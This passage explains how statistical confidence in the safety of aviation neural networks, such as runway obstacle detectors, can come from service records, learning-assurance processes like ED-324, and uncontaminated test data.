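A development process can support a numerical claim if enough products have been through it. Suppose 100 programs developed in the same way have been in service long enough to reveal any dangerous fault, and none has shown one. The arithmetic used for failure-free testing then gives 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of such programs contain a dangerous fault. That would be a reasonable starting belief for the conservative Bayesian method, provided the next program is similar to the others. But the figure comes from the programs' service record, and the process only provides a reason to group them together.

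ED-324 is unpublished, so there is no long record of products built to it. Even after 30 approved components had served without a dangerous failure, up to about 10% of components built the same way could still be unsafe. The components might also have little in common. For example, the success of runway detectors would be little evidence that a network that predicts engine wear is safe.

Conventional processes also aim to remove every fault, while learning assurance accepts a network that makes some mistakes. Following all eight steps perfectly could produce a detector that misses one obstacle in 100 or one in 10,000, and only measurement would show which. The process is still important because it makes the measurement believable. If 1,000 of the detector's 3,000 test obstacles came from airports that also supplied training images, the developers might have to discard them, and the remaining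 2,000 would support only a weaker limit of 1.5 misses in 1,000. Without good records from the data-collection step, nobody would know that the original figure was too optimistic.
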